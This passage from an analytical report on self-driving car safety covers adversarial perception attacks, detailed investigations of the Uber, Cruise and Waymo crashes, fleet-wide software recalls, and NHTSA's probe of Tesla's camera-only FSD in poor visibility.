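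A stored map could show that a stop sign in the middle of a highway is probably fake, or show where a hidden one is. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested use maps this way. A car that always gave its map priority over its cameras would also ignore a real temporary stop sign at a construction site.

Lidar can also help detect a projected pedestrian, because the projection has no solid body. Its shape measurements can't distinguish projected lane lines from painted ones, since both are flat, and lidar can't show whether a written instruction is genuine.

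Ignoring all text would stop attacks that use written commands, but it would also make the car ignore workers holding signs to direct traffic. Accepting only authenticated instructions works in a closed setting with known users, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that the software must instead check whether an instruction is appropriate in its surroundings. Human drivers do this when they follow a worker's sign but still stop for someone on the road.

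Software can also check for signs of an attack while the car is driving. Nguyen and colleagues found that some attacks on their robots slowed the processor, while others changed the steering without affecting processor speed. The projected lane lines caused a large steering error with no extra processing time, so a monitor that checked only the computer's workload would not have detected them.

### Attacks on public roads

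None of these studies reports a public-road crash attributed to an adversarial pattern, a false lidar return or a deceptive sign. The evidence of danger comes from simulations, robots, recorded images and cars on a closed parking roof. It shows that such attacks are possible under some conditions, but not how often anyone attempts them.

An attack could have occurred even though none has been reported. Investigators would need the camera images from before the crash, and a projected marking leaves no trace on the road once the projector is off. Even with the images, they could find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary perception error. A detector can miss a stop sign because of a pattern designed to fool it, rust or low sun, and the car's records may show only that the sign was missing from its estimate.

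## What investigations of single crashes found

After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes recover what the software detected, how it labeled each object and where it predicted the object would go. The most detailed public record of this kind comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of March 18, 2018, as she walked a bicycle across a road.

### A pedestrian under three labels

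Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software, which was still under development. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling in the right-hand through lane at about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lights.

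The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' final report.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
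| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its label. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an object labeled "other" no goal and treated it as fixed in place. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

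Each time Herzberg's label changed to "vehicle" or "other", the software therefore treated her as an object with no known motion and predicted that she would stay still. If the label then lasted long enough for the software to record a few positions, it used the goal to predict that the vehicle or bicycle would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction included her walking sideways into the car's path.

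The software also did not assign a goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted the woman's path from her measured velocity, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Her earlier positions are approximate, but a straight line through two of them would have given the software a usable forecast of the conflict 3.9 seconds before the impact. She was about 3 meters from the median curb when radar first detected her. She entered the left through lane, about 6 meters from the curb, 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 meters per second. That lane is 4.1 meters wide, so at the same pace she would reach the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before the impact. In the log, she is first partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact.

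Some doubt about the label was reasonable, since a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist. But her position did not depend on the label, and a tracker can keep one record of movement while the class probabilities change. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep such a record and to allow for people crossing mid-block. When the company reran the sensor data, the new software classified her correctly at 88 meters and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, using a crash it already knew about.

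### The distance available for braking

NTSB estimates that the car was about 350 feet, or 107 meters, from Herzberg when radar first detected her. Uber had limited its software to braking at 7 meters per second squared. From 45 miles per hour, or 20.1 meters per second, the stopping distance at that rate is

20.1² / (2 × 7) = 29 meters

The car could therefore have continued at full speed for another 78 meters, or 3.9 seconds, and still stopped in time.

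This estimate ignores the time braking takes to build up. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 meters per second squared each second, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. That raises the stopping distance to about 42 meters, still well under half the distance available. To stop within those limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact, when the software's latest forecast was that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

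### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required harder braking, or braking that built up faster, than the software's limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. Setting a detection threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

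After the delay, if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking couldn't prevent it, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the suppression began, based on its recorded speeds. The table gives rough estimates of how fast it would have been going when it reached her with different kinds of braking from that moment.

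| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at Uber's limit | About 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, the average rate that police found the car could achieve | Stops just short of her |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the cap on how quickly braking could increase would have used up most of the time gained. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the cap to 20 meters per second squared per second, and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the force of an impact.

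Volvo's standard emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the test software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar result on a track, where a real car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

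### What an attentive driver could have done

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She steered 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers mostly watch their own lane, so the NTSB did not assume that an attentive driver would have seen her then. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet (74 meters) from her, and from then on she would have been within a driver's normal field of view. The investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

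That figure is conservative because it subtracts the time a braking car takes to stop from the time left before the impact, even though a braking car would also take longer to reach the same spot. With full braking, the car needed about 21 meters to stop, so it could have traveled the other 53 meters at full speed, which takes 2.6 seconds. Attentive drivers take about 1.5 seconds to act on a hazard after detecting it. The NTSB's conclusion that the operator would "likely" have had time therefore seems well founded, though the margin was not huge.

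Footage from the car makes the night look much darker than it was, so people who judged the crash by the video alone would have underestimated what a driver could see. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably farther.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The agency described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

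The crash combined a common human error with one that an attentive driver would not make. A driver who can't tell whether a shape ahead is a cyclist or a pedestrian still sees that it is crossing the road. The software detected Herzberg at a distance where a good driver might not have, but then failed at the much easier task of working out where she was going. Uber's training prepared its human operators for jaywalkers, whom they occasionally met on these roads.

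### A bus whose front section was out of sight

Two crashes in San Francisco in 2023 involved driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors's former robotaxi company. In the first, on March 23, a city bus pulled out from a stop and then halted, and a Cruise car ran into the back of it at about 10 miles per hour. The bus was articulated, meaning it had two sections joined by a flexible link.

Cruise explained the error when it recalled the software in 300 cars. The car had earlier detected both sections of the bus and identified that the bus could bend. Then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the rear would follow the front, so the car kept reacting to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear section directly ahead, and it braked too late.

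Many networks lose track of an object once something hides it, but this software kept estimating the position of the hidden front section and relied on that estimate over the rear section, a large object in plain view. Its world model contained both sections but assigned too little uncertainty to the hidden one. In a Kalman filter, the variance of anything unmeasured grows with every predict step. If the uncertainty in the front section's position had grown to 2 meters while lidar measured the rear section to within 10 centimeters, the filter would have given the measurement more than 99% of the weight. Cruise's description suggests that its software did nothing comparable, though the company has not published the code.

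Human drivers also hit buses, mostly because they are looking elsewhere or following too closely. A driver watching this bus would have braked as its rear bumper got closer, without needing to work out what the front of the bus was doing.

### A person under the car

In the second crash, on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that the car dragged her 20 feet.

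Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and published the findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the road by pulling over after a side impact, and it reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath it. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs, but the software did not recognize and track them as part of a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

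The software's world model did not include the space under the car. A driver might have inferred that the woman was there, because she had been in front of the car a moment earlier and was no longer visible in front or to either side. The software could in principle have done the same, much as Nyberg and colleagues' planner does for hidden road users. But Cruise's software had selected one explanation for the impact, and under that explanation a short drive to the curb endangered nobody.

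### A child near a school

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. Once she came into view, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, then stopped almost immediately. It moved to the curb only later, after a remote assistance agent who had called 911 directed it there. It is hard to determine whether the car should have been going slower before she appeared.

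According to NTSB's preliminary account, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It then turned left and drove past five vehicles queuing in the opposite direction at the school's stop sign. The girl had got out of the last vehicle in the queue. The speed limit had risen from 15 to 25 miles per hour about 40 feet before the impact. In its opening notice, NHTSA also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA says the girl emerged from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB says she crossed between two queued cars. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

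Two miles per hour may have made the difference between a collision and a near miss. Braking at a given strength over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. The Waymo's braking took off at least

17² − 6² = 253

and 15² is only 225. A car traveling at 15 miles per hour that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. This assumes that she stepped out when the car was at the same point on the street, and a slower car would actually have been somewhere else at that moment. It shows how much depends on the approach speed, not that the Waymo broke any limit.

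### Waymo's modeled attentive driver

Waymo did not name the model behind its estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, believes it resembles Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

In the testing program described by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, NIEON serves as the standard that Waymo's software has to match or beat across groups of scenarios. Researchers fitted its response times and maneuvers to data from human drivers. Three of its assumptions matter here:

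- The modeled driver is sober and never looks away. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level.
- Waymo simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever result is best. A real driver has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out.
- The tests cover only situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond.

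The first two assumptions make NIEON a demanding standard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the modeled driver prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury when placed in the responding role. The third assumption makes the standard lenient, because a test that begins when the child steps out does not account for slowing down beforehand. Some applications also require expert judgment.

Waymo's two impact speeds imply that the driver who hits the girl at 14 miles per hour started braking only about a quarter of a second later than the one who hits her at 6, if both brake at 8 meters per second squared from 17 miles per hour. The comparison is therefore sensitive to small errors in the model. In a newer model, described in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), removing the time a driver needs to move a foot between pedals made the modeled driver brake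 about 0.2 seconds sooner, which is nearly the whole difference in Santa Monica.

Under the same assumptions, the slower-reacting human would have stopped before reaching the girl if driving at about 12 miles per hour or less. Waymo's claim about the car's reaction and its critics' objection to the approach speed can therefore both be correct.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman makes this objection to both Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox car hit the opening door of a parked vehicle, and Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. A careful driver who had just seen someone park might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened. Koopman accepts that such models are useful but argues that they don't account for the negligence of failing to respond to an obviously risky setting. He also told Axios that young drivers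 have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo and researchers at TU Delft have since introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, a model that could address part of the objection (Waymo, 2026). While NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, ReD also simulates how a driver updates beliefs about other people's intentions and chooses a maneuver. Waymo says it can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. A simulation that started at the school's front door, with the queue and the other children in view, would test the car's caution better than one that started when the girl appeared. Its result would depend on how much risk the modeled driver associates with a school at drop-off time, which Waymo and Koopman disagree about.

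### Whether probabilities can amount to judgment

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued more generally in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty. In her view, a self-driving car's software, like a language model, makes statistical guesses from patterns in its data without understanding the situation or its context, and it can't account for unobserved factors that a person would consider.

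One reply is that probability theory was designed for decisions under uncertainty. A planner that maximizes expected reward using good probability estimates will slow down for unlikely dangers, look for more information and respond to people it cannot see. On this view, the software in these crashes failed because it used probabilities badly, and better estimates would have fixed it.

The Tempe crash mostly supports the reply. The software discarded measurements it could have used to compute the probability that Herzberg would keep walking, so the failure was not a poor decision based on a careful probability. Suppose it had assigned even a 10% chance to her continuing across the road. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 units for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for slowing down, the expected penalty for not slowing would have been 100 units, and the planner would have slowed down. The bus crash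 also supports the reply, because an ordinary filter would have become less certain about a section of the bus that was no longer visible.

But in Tempe the developers had also left mid-block crossing off the list of goals, and Cummings has a stronger case here. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the evidence, so a possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the sensors measure. A possibility missing from the model has no probability to update. A human driver can add one on the spot, but in these systems a developer has to decide to include it months before the crash, without seeing the street.

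The dragging fits her argument best. A planner that assigned even a 1% chance to a person being under the car would have stayed put, because the expected penalty for moving would have been 10 units, much more than the penalty for blocking a lane for a few minutes. A better estimate of which side the impact came from would not have produced that decision. A human driver who has felt a bump and lost sight of a pedestrian can stop and check without first classifying the event.

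Developers could add "person under the car" to the model, which would help if the same thing happened again but not with other possibilities that nobody had listed. A rule to stay put after any unexplained impact would cover more cases. Developers who add such a rule are judging that the software should not rely on its own best guess in those moments. Large vision-language models might generate explanations that no developer had thought of, but they are slow, and their written reasoning does not reliably determine the path they output.

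The public accounts of the Santa Monica crash don't give enough information to tell whether the car's planner or its world model was at fault. A driver who is cautious outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is making a kind of estimate, based on having seen many children run between cars. A network could learn the same association from the time, the map, the queue and the crossing guard. Neither Waymo nor NTSB has published the probability, if any, that the car's software assigned to a child appearing from the queue. The planner's penalties were at fault if that probability was high and the car was still travelling at 17 mph, while the world model was at fault if it was close to zero. When Axios asked Cummings about the crash, she said that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the car.

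Her argument also compares the software with a person exercising judgment, but the operator in Tempe was not doing so. Uber's design relied on human judgment when the software could no longer handle the situation, and by then the operator had one second left to react.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators choose crashes for their severity or public importance, so these cases are a poor guide to how often a given failure happens. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. Uber's fleet had also completed the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The software may well have repeatedly relabeled a pedestrian on some of those trips without causing harm, but investigators don't examine uneventful trips.

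Famous crashes shape public opinion far more than uneventful miles do. According to IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence in driverless cars. IIHS adds that companies other than Waymo publish little or no data on how far their cars drive, and no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, readers can't compare crash rates or tell whether a crash reflects an unusually bad system or bad luck.

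Hindsight can make a crash look easier to predict than it was, even when the facts are solid. Anyone who knows that Herzberg kept walking can draw a line through her positions and see the collision coming. The software had to make predictions for every object on the road, and a rule that predicted a crossing from any two sideways positions would also produce false alarms. Uber reported that removing the suppression period, along with its other changes, had not caused more hard braking for imaginary hazards. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, much easier conditions than a 45-mile-per-hour road at night. Hindsight also affects the calculation that a Waymo at 15 miles per hour would have stopped, because it considers only the street where a child ran out, among the thousands that the fleet drove along that morning.

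Much of the evidence also comes from the companies under investigation. Uber supplied the Tempe data and the playback of what its sensors had recorded, and employees of Uber and Volvo belonged to the group that examined the car's automation. NTSB checked the recorded speeds against data from the Volvo's own modules, and the two matched. It had no second source for the labels and predicted paths, which are the most revealing part of the record. Still, Uber had little reason to invent data that made its software look bad.

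Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the October crash left out that the car had dragged the woman, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million. Investigators who relied on those reports would have learned that the car braked for a pedestrian thrown into its path by another car, but would have missed the dragging, the most serious failure. In the Santa Monica case, NTSB has video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the Waymo, so it can check the car's approach and the girl's movements against a source that the company does not control.

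## Failures that recur across a fleet

When a self-driving car misjudges a turn and crashes, someone should check whether the rest of the fleet would make the same mistake at the same corner, because every car runs the same program. A human driver's crash doesn't call for a similar check of thousands of other drivers. In the United States, that job belongs to NHTSA, which investigates whole populations of vehicles for defects and can seek a recall. A software recall usually means an over-the-air update, with no visit to a workshop.

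### One fault in every car

Manufacturers have to estimate the share of recalled vehicles that have the defect. The share may be a few percent when the defect is a badly made part, but Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that drove past stopped school buses, puts it at 100% of 3,067 vehicles.

Human drivers' errors are mostly independent. If one driver looks at a phone and another misjudges a motorcycle's speed, neither mistake makes the other more likely. But some causes affect many drivers at once, such as low sun on a road or drinking on a holiday.

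Sharing a fault doesn't by itself change the average number of failures. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The fleet should expect three failures a day, however closely the cars' failures are linked. The link affects how much the daily number varies. For N cars with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two cars,

variance = N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

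If the failures are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the fleet almost never has more than ten failures in a day. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 9.6. With a correlation of 1, the fleet has no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and 3,000 failures on the remaining day.

Whether cars fail at the same time depends on what triggers the fault as well as on their shared code. Cars encounter school buses one at a time, so a fault in responding to them produces violations spread over many weeks. A power cut affects every car in a city at once, and a city that has coped with three stalled cars a day for years may have no way to deal with 3,000 in one evening.

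A software update can improve the driving of a whole fleet within days, whereas a person who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. An update can also spread a new fault to the whole fleet, as happened with the school buses.

The total harm from a shared fault depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose a fault causes one incident per 10,000 days of driving by a single car, and engineers need ten incidents to see the pattern and another 30 days to fix it. A fleet of 3,000 cars has 0.3 incidents a day, so engineers see the pattern after about 33 days, and nine more incidents happen during the repair, for a total of 19. A fleet of 20,000 has two a day, so engineers see the pattern after only 5 days, but 60 more incidents happen during the repair, for a total of 70. The company can avoid most of the incidents during the repair by keeping its cars away from whatever triggers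 the fault, though this reduces service.

### Tesla's check on its own vision

NHTSA is investigating about 3.2 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system that a human must supervise. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. This degradation detection system is similar to the out-of-distribution detectors that researchers test on benchmarks.

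NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, based on four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

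The software in these cars missed a vehicle and also missed the evidence that its view was poor. A person driving into low sun may not see the car ahead either, but knows about the glare and so has a reason to slow down, even though many dazzled drivers still go too fast. When a planner's input shows an empty road and includes no warning about poor visibility, nothing in that input indicates that the car should slow down.

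A warning just before impact is of little use. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 40 meters in the 1.5 seconds an attentive driver typically needs to react, and about 45 more while braking hard. To stop short of a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the warning at least 85 meters away, which at that speed is 3.2 seconds before impact.

Tesla's reply relies mainly on an update that it began developing on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is a weak claim, since "affected" need not mean "prevented", and Tesla identified no such effect for the other six crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

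Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Elon Musk has said that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that the processing throws away, but not light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens, or detail in pixels that the sun has pushed to their maximum value.

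On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency stated concerns about both the original detection system and the updated one, and listed six more recent incidents to examine. It must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

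### False alarms and a softer warning

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, gives a better idea of what the investigators suspect. In 2024 Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and wants any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asks for the detector's thresholds, its counts of correct and false alarms, and any trade-off Tesla saw when it tried to reduce needless braking in poor visibility.

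False alarms are a problem for any warning about a rare condition. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also goes off in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. More than nine alarms in ten are false, even though the detector would look excellent on a benchmark with equal numbers of clear and foggy images. Drivers soon learn to ignore such an alarm, and the developer has a reason to make it quieter or raise its threshold. This may have happened at Tesla, although NHTSA was still asking about it.

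The agency also suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were supposed to intervene. In its letter, it lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the sun is low. The system in the Tempe crash also relied on a person to step in while giving that person little reason to stay alert.

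Tesla had until August 12 to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, reports that the investigation was still open in early December 2026, without a recall. It adds that FSD V15, released in November, changed how the car sets its speed in bad weather.

### The argument over camera-only sensing

Musk opposes extra sensors partly because of their cost. He also argues that when two sensors disagree, the software has to decide which to rely on, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than the limits of a single sensor. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla built its own high-resolution radar, fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, and then gave it up on the grounds that it added more noise than signal.

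A radar echo from a metal sign or a bridge can resemble one from a stopped vehicle. But a disagreement between the radar and the camera still carries information, and Bayes' rule gives some idea of how much. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a stopped vehicle ahead. The radar detects 90% of such vehicles and reports one 2% of the time when none is there. The camera misses 2% of stopped vehicles in clear weather and 60% in glare, and it never reports one that isn't there. Suppose also that the two sensors make their errors independently.

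| What the software has | Chance of a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| Clear weather, camera reports nothing, radar reports a vehicle | 0.9% |
| Glare, camera reports nothing, no radar | 0.6% |
| Glare, camera reports nothing, radar reports a vehicle | 21% |

In clear weather the camera's reading nearly cancels the radar's, so the car need not brake hard for every echo. In glare the radar raises the chance from 0.6% to 21%, which is more than enough reason to slow down. These figures are invented. The benefit depends on the software detecting the glare, which NHTSA thinks Tesla's cars failed to do. If the software misses the glare, it will give the camera too much weight and discount the echo.

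Tesla's engineers may have had similar doubts. During the preliminary evaluation, the company gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. In its letter, NHTSA asks for every email, test record and meeting note connected with the document, which may argue for something narrower than its title suggests. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Electrek, says engineers warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. It adds that Musk later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no radar on the market was good enough.

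The investigation may not settle the argument. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, so Tesla could conceivably satisfy the agency with a better warning and no new hardware. It's also impossible to tell from nine crashes how the same cars would have done with radar. Extra sensors would help only with failures of measurement, and Waymo has repeatedly recalled its cars over other kinds of failure, even though they have cameras, lidar and radar.

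### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. In October 2025, after a video from Atlanta appeared in the media, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). According to a letter from NHTSA, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

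In late November Austin ISD, the public school district of Austin, Texas, told Waymo it had counted 19 school bus safety violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of a Reuters story.

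The cars described in Waymo's December 2025 recall report had slowed or stopped for the school bus, so they must have detected it. The report attributes the failures to two parts of the software that run after perception. One was a long-standing feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, which for Waymo included school buses. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which came with a release dated August 20 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and drove the car on to clear the way.

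The software was therefore wrong partly in its interpretation, since the bus wasn't about to move, and partly in its planning, since it ranked getting out of the way above staying put. Waymo says the feature had not caused this behavior before the predictor changed. An engineer testing the new predictor by itself might have found it better on average and still missed its effect on a rule elsewhere in the program. A human driver could also worry about blocking a bus, but would know from the extended stop arm that it wasn't about to leave.

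Waymo recorded the first such event on September 22 and found the cause in October. It sent a fix to the cars between November 5 and November 17, ahead of the normal release schedule. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behavior and no collisions. It also points out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That probably reduced the danger considerably, although prompt detection doesn't always leave enough room to stop, as the Santa Monica collision showed.

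### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo, when it announced the recall, called the update sufficient and said it would keep operating near Austin's schools. By mid-January the school district had counted 24 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another Waymo car passed a school bus on March 25.

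On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate and find out what caused the later school bus incidents. The agency says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when every affected car had the new software. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Koopman had already written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't fully address the problem.

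The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the fault was widespread for about two months before the fix and the period since then is much longer. If there had been 12 incidents in the 8 school weeks before the fix and 20 in the 30 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half.

Austin's numbers show that the fix did not end the violations, but they are too small to show whether it reduced them. The count rose by five between the letter in late November and the middle of January, a period of about five school weeks after allowing for holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight violations in that time, but even if the rate had not changed, there would be a 24% chance of five or fewer.

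At least one of the later incidents had a cause that the recall report doesn't mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

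In this case, the software registered high uncertainty and sent a request to a remote agent, who gave the wrong answer. An update that changes the car's priorities can't correct that mistake. Letting the car remain stopped when strong sensor evidence contradicts the agent's answer might help, but remote agents are there to overrule the software when it is wrong.

Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning, one of them following the Waymo. Passing a stopped school bus is evidently a common human offense, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do it before deciding on the recall. The five drivers in Austin may each have had a different reason, such as impatience or not noticing the lights, and fining them would not necessarily change how anyone drives in Atlanta. Waymo's two months of violations, however, came from a single software release.

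### Gates, towed trucks and closed lanes

Several other Waymo recalls involved things that its software represented badly or ranked wrongly.

| Recall | What the cars did | Where Waymo's account places the fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an angle | Prediction of the truck's motion |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed | Response to barriers, with no stage singled out |
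| May 2026 | Drove into a flooded road after slowing down | Planning |
| June 2026 | Drove into closed freeway construction zones | Recognition of the zone, planning, or both |

Two Waymos hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023, an especially clear case of a repeated failure. The pickup faced backward and stuck out at an angle behind the tow truck, and the Waymo software mispredicted where it would go. A predictor that expects a vehicle to travel roughly the way it points will be wrong about one that is being towed backward. A person who sees the tow truck knows at once that the pickup will follow it, so it would have been a remarkable coincidence for two human drivers to hit it. The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in San Francisco made a related mistake about how two connected parts move.

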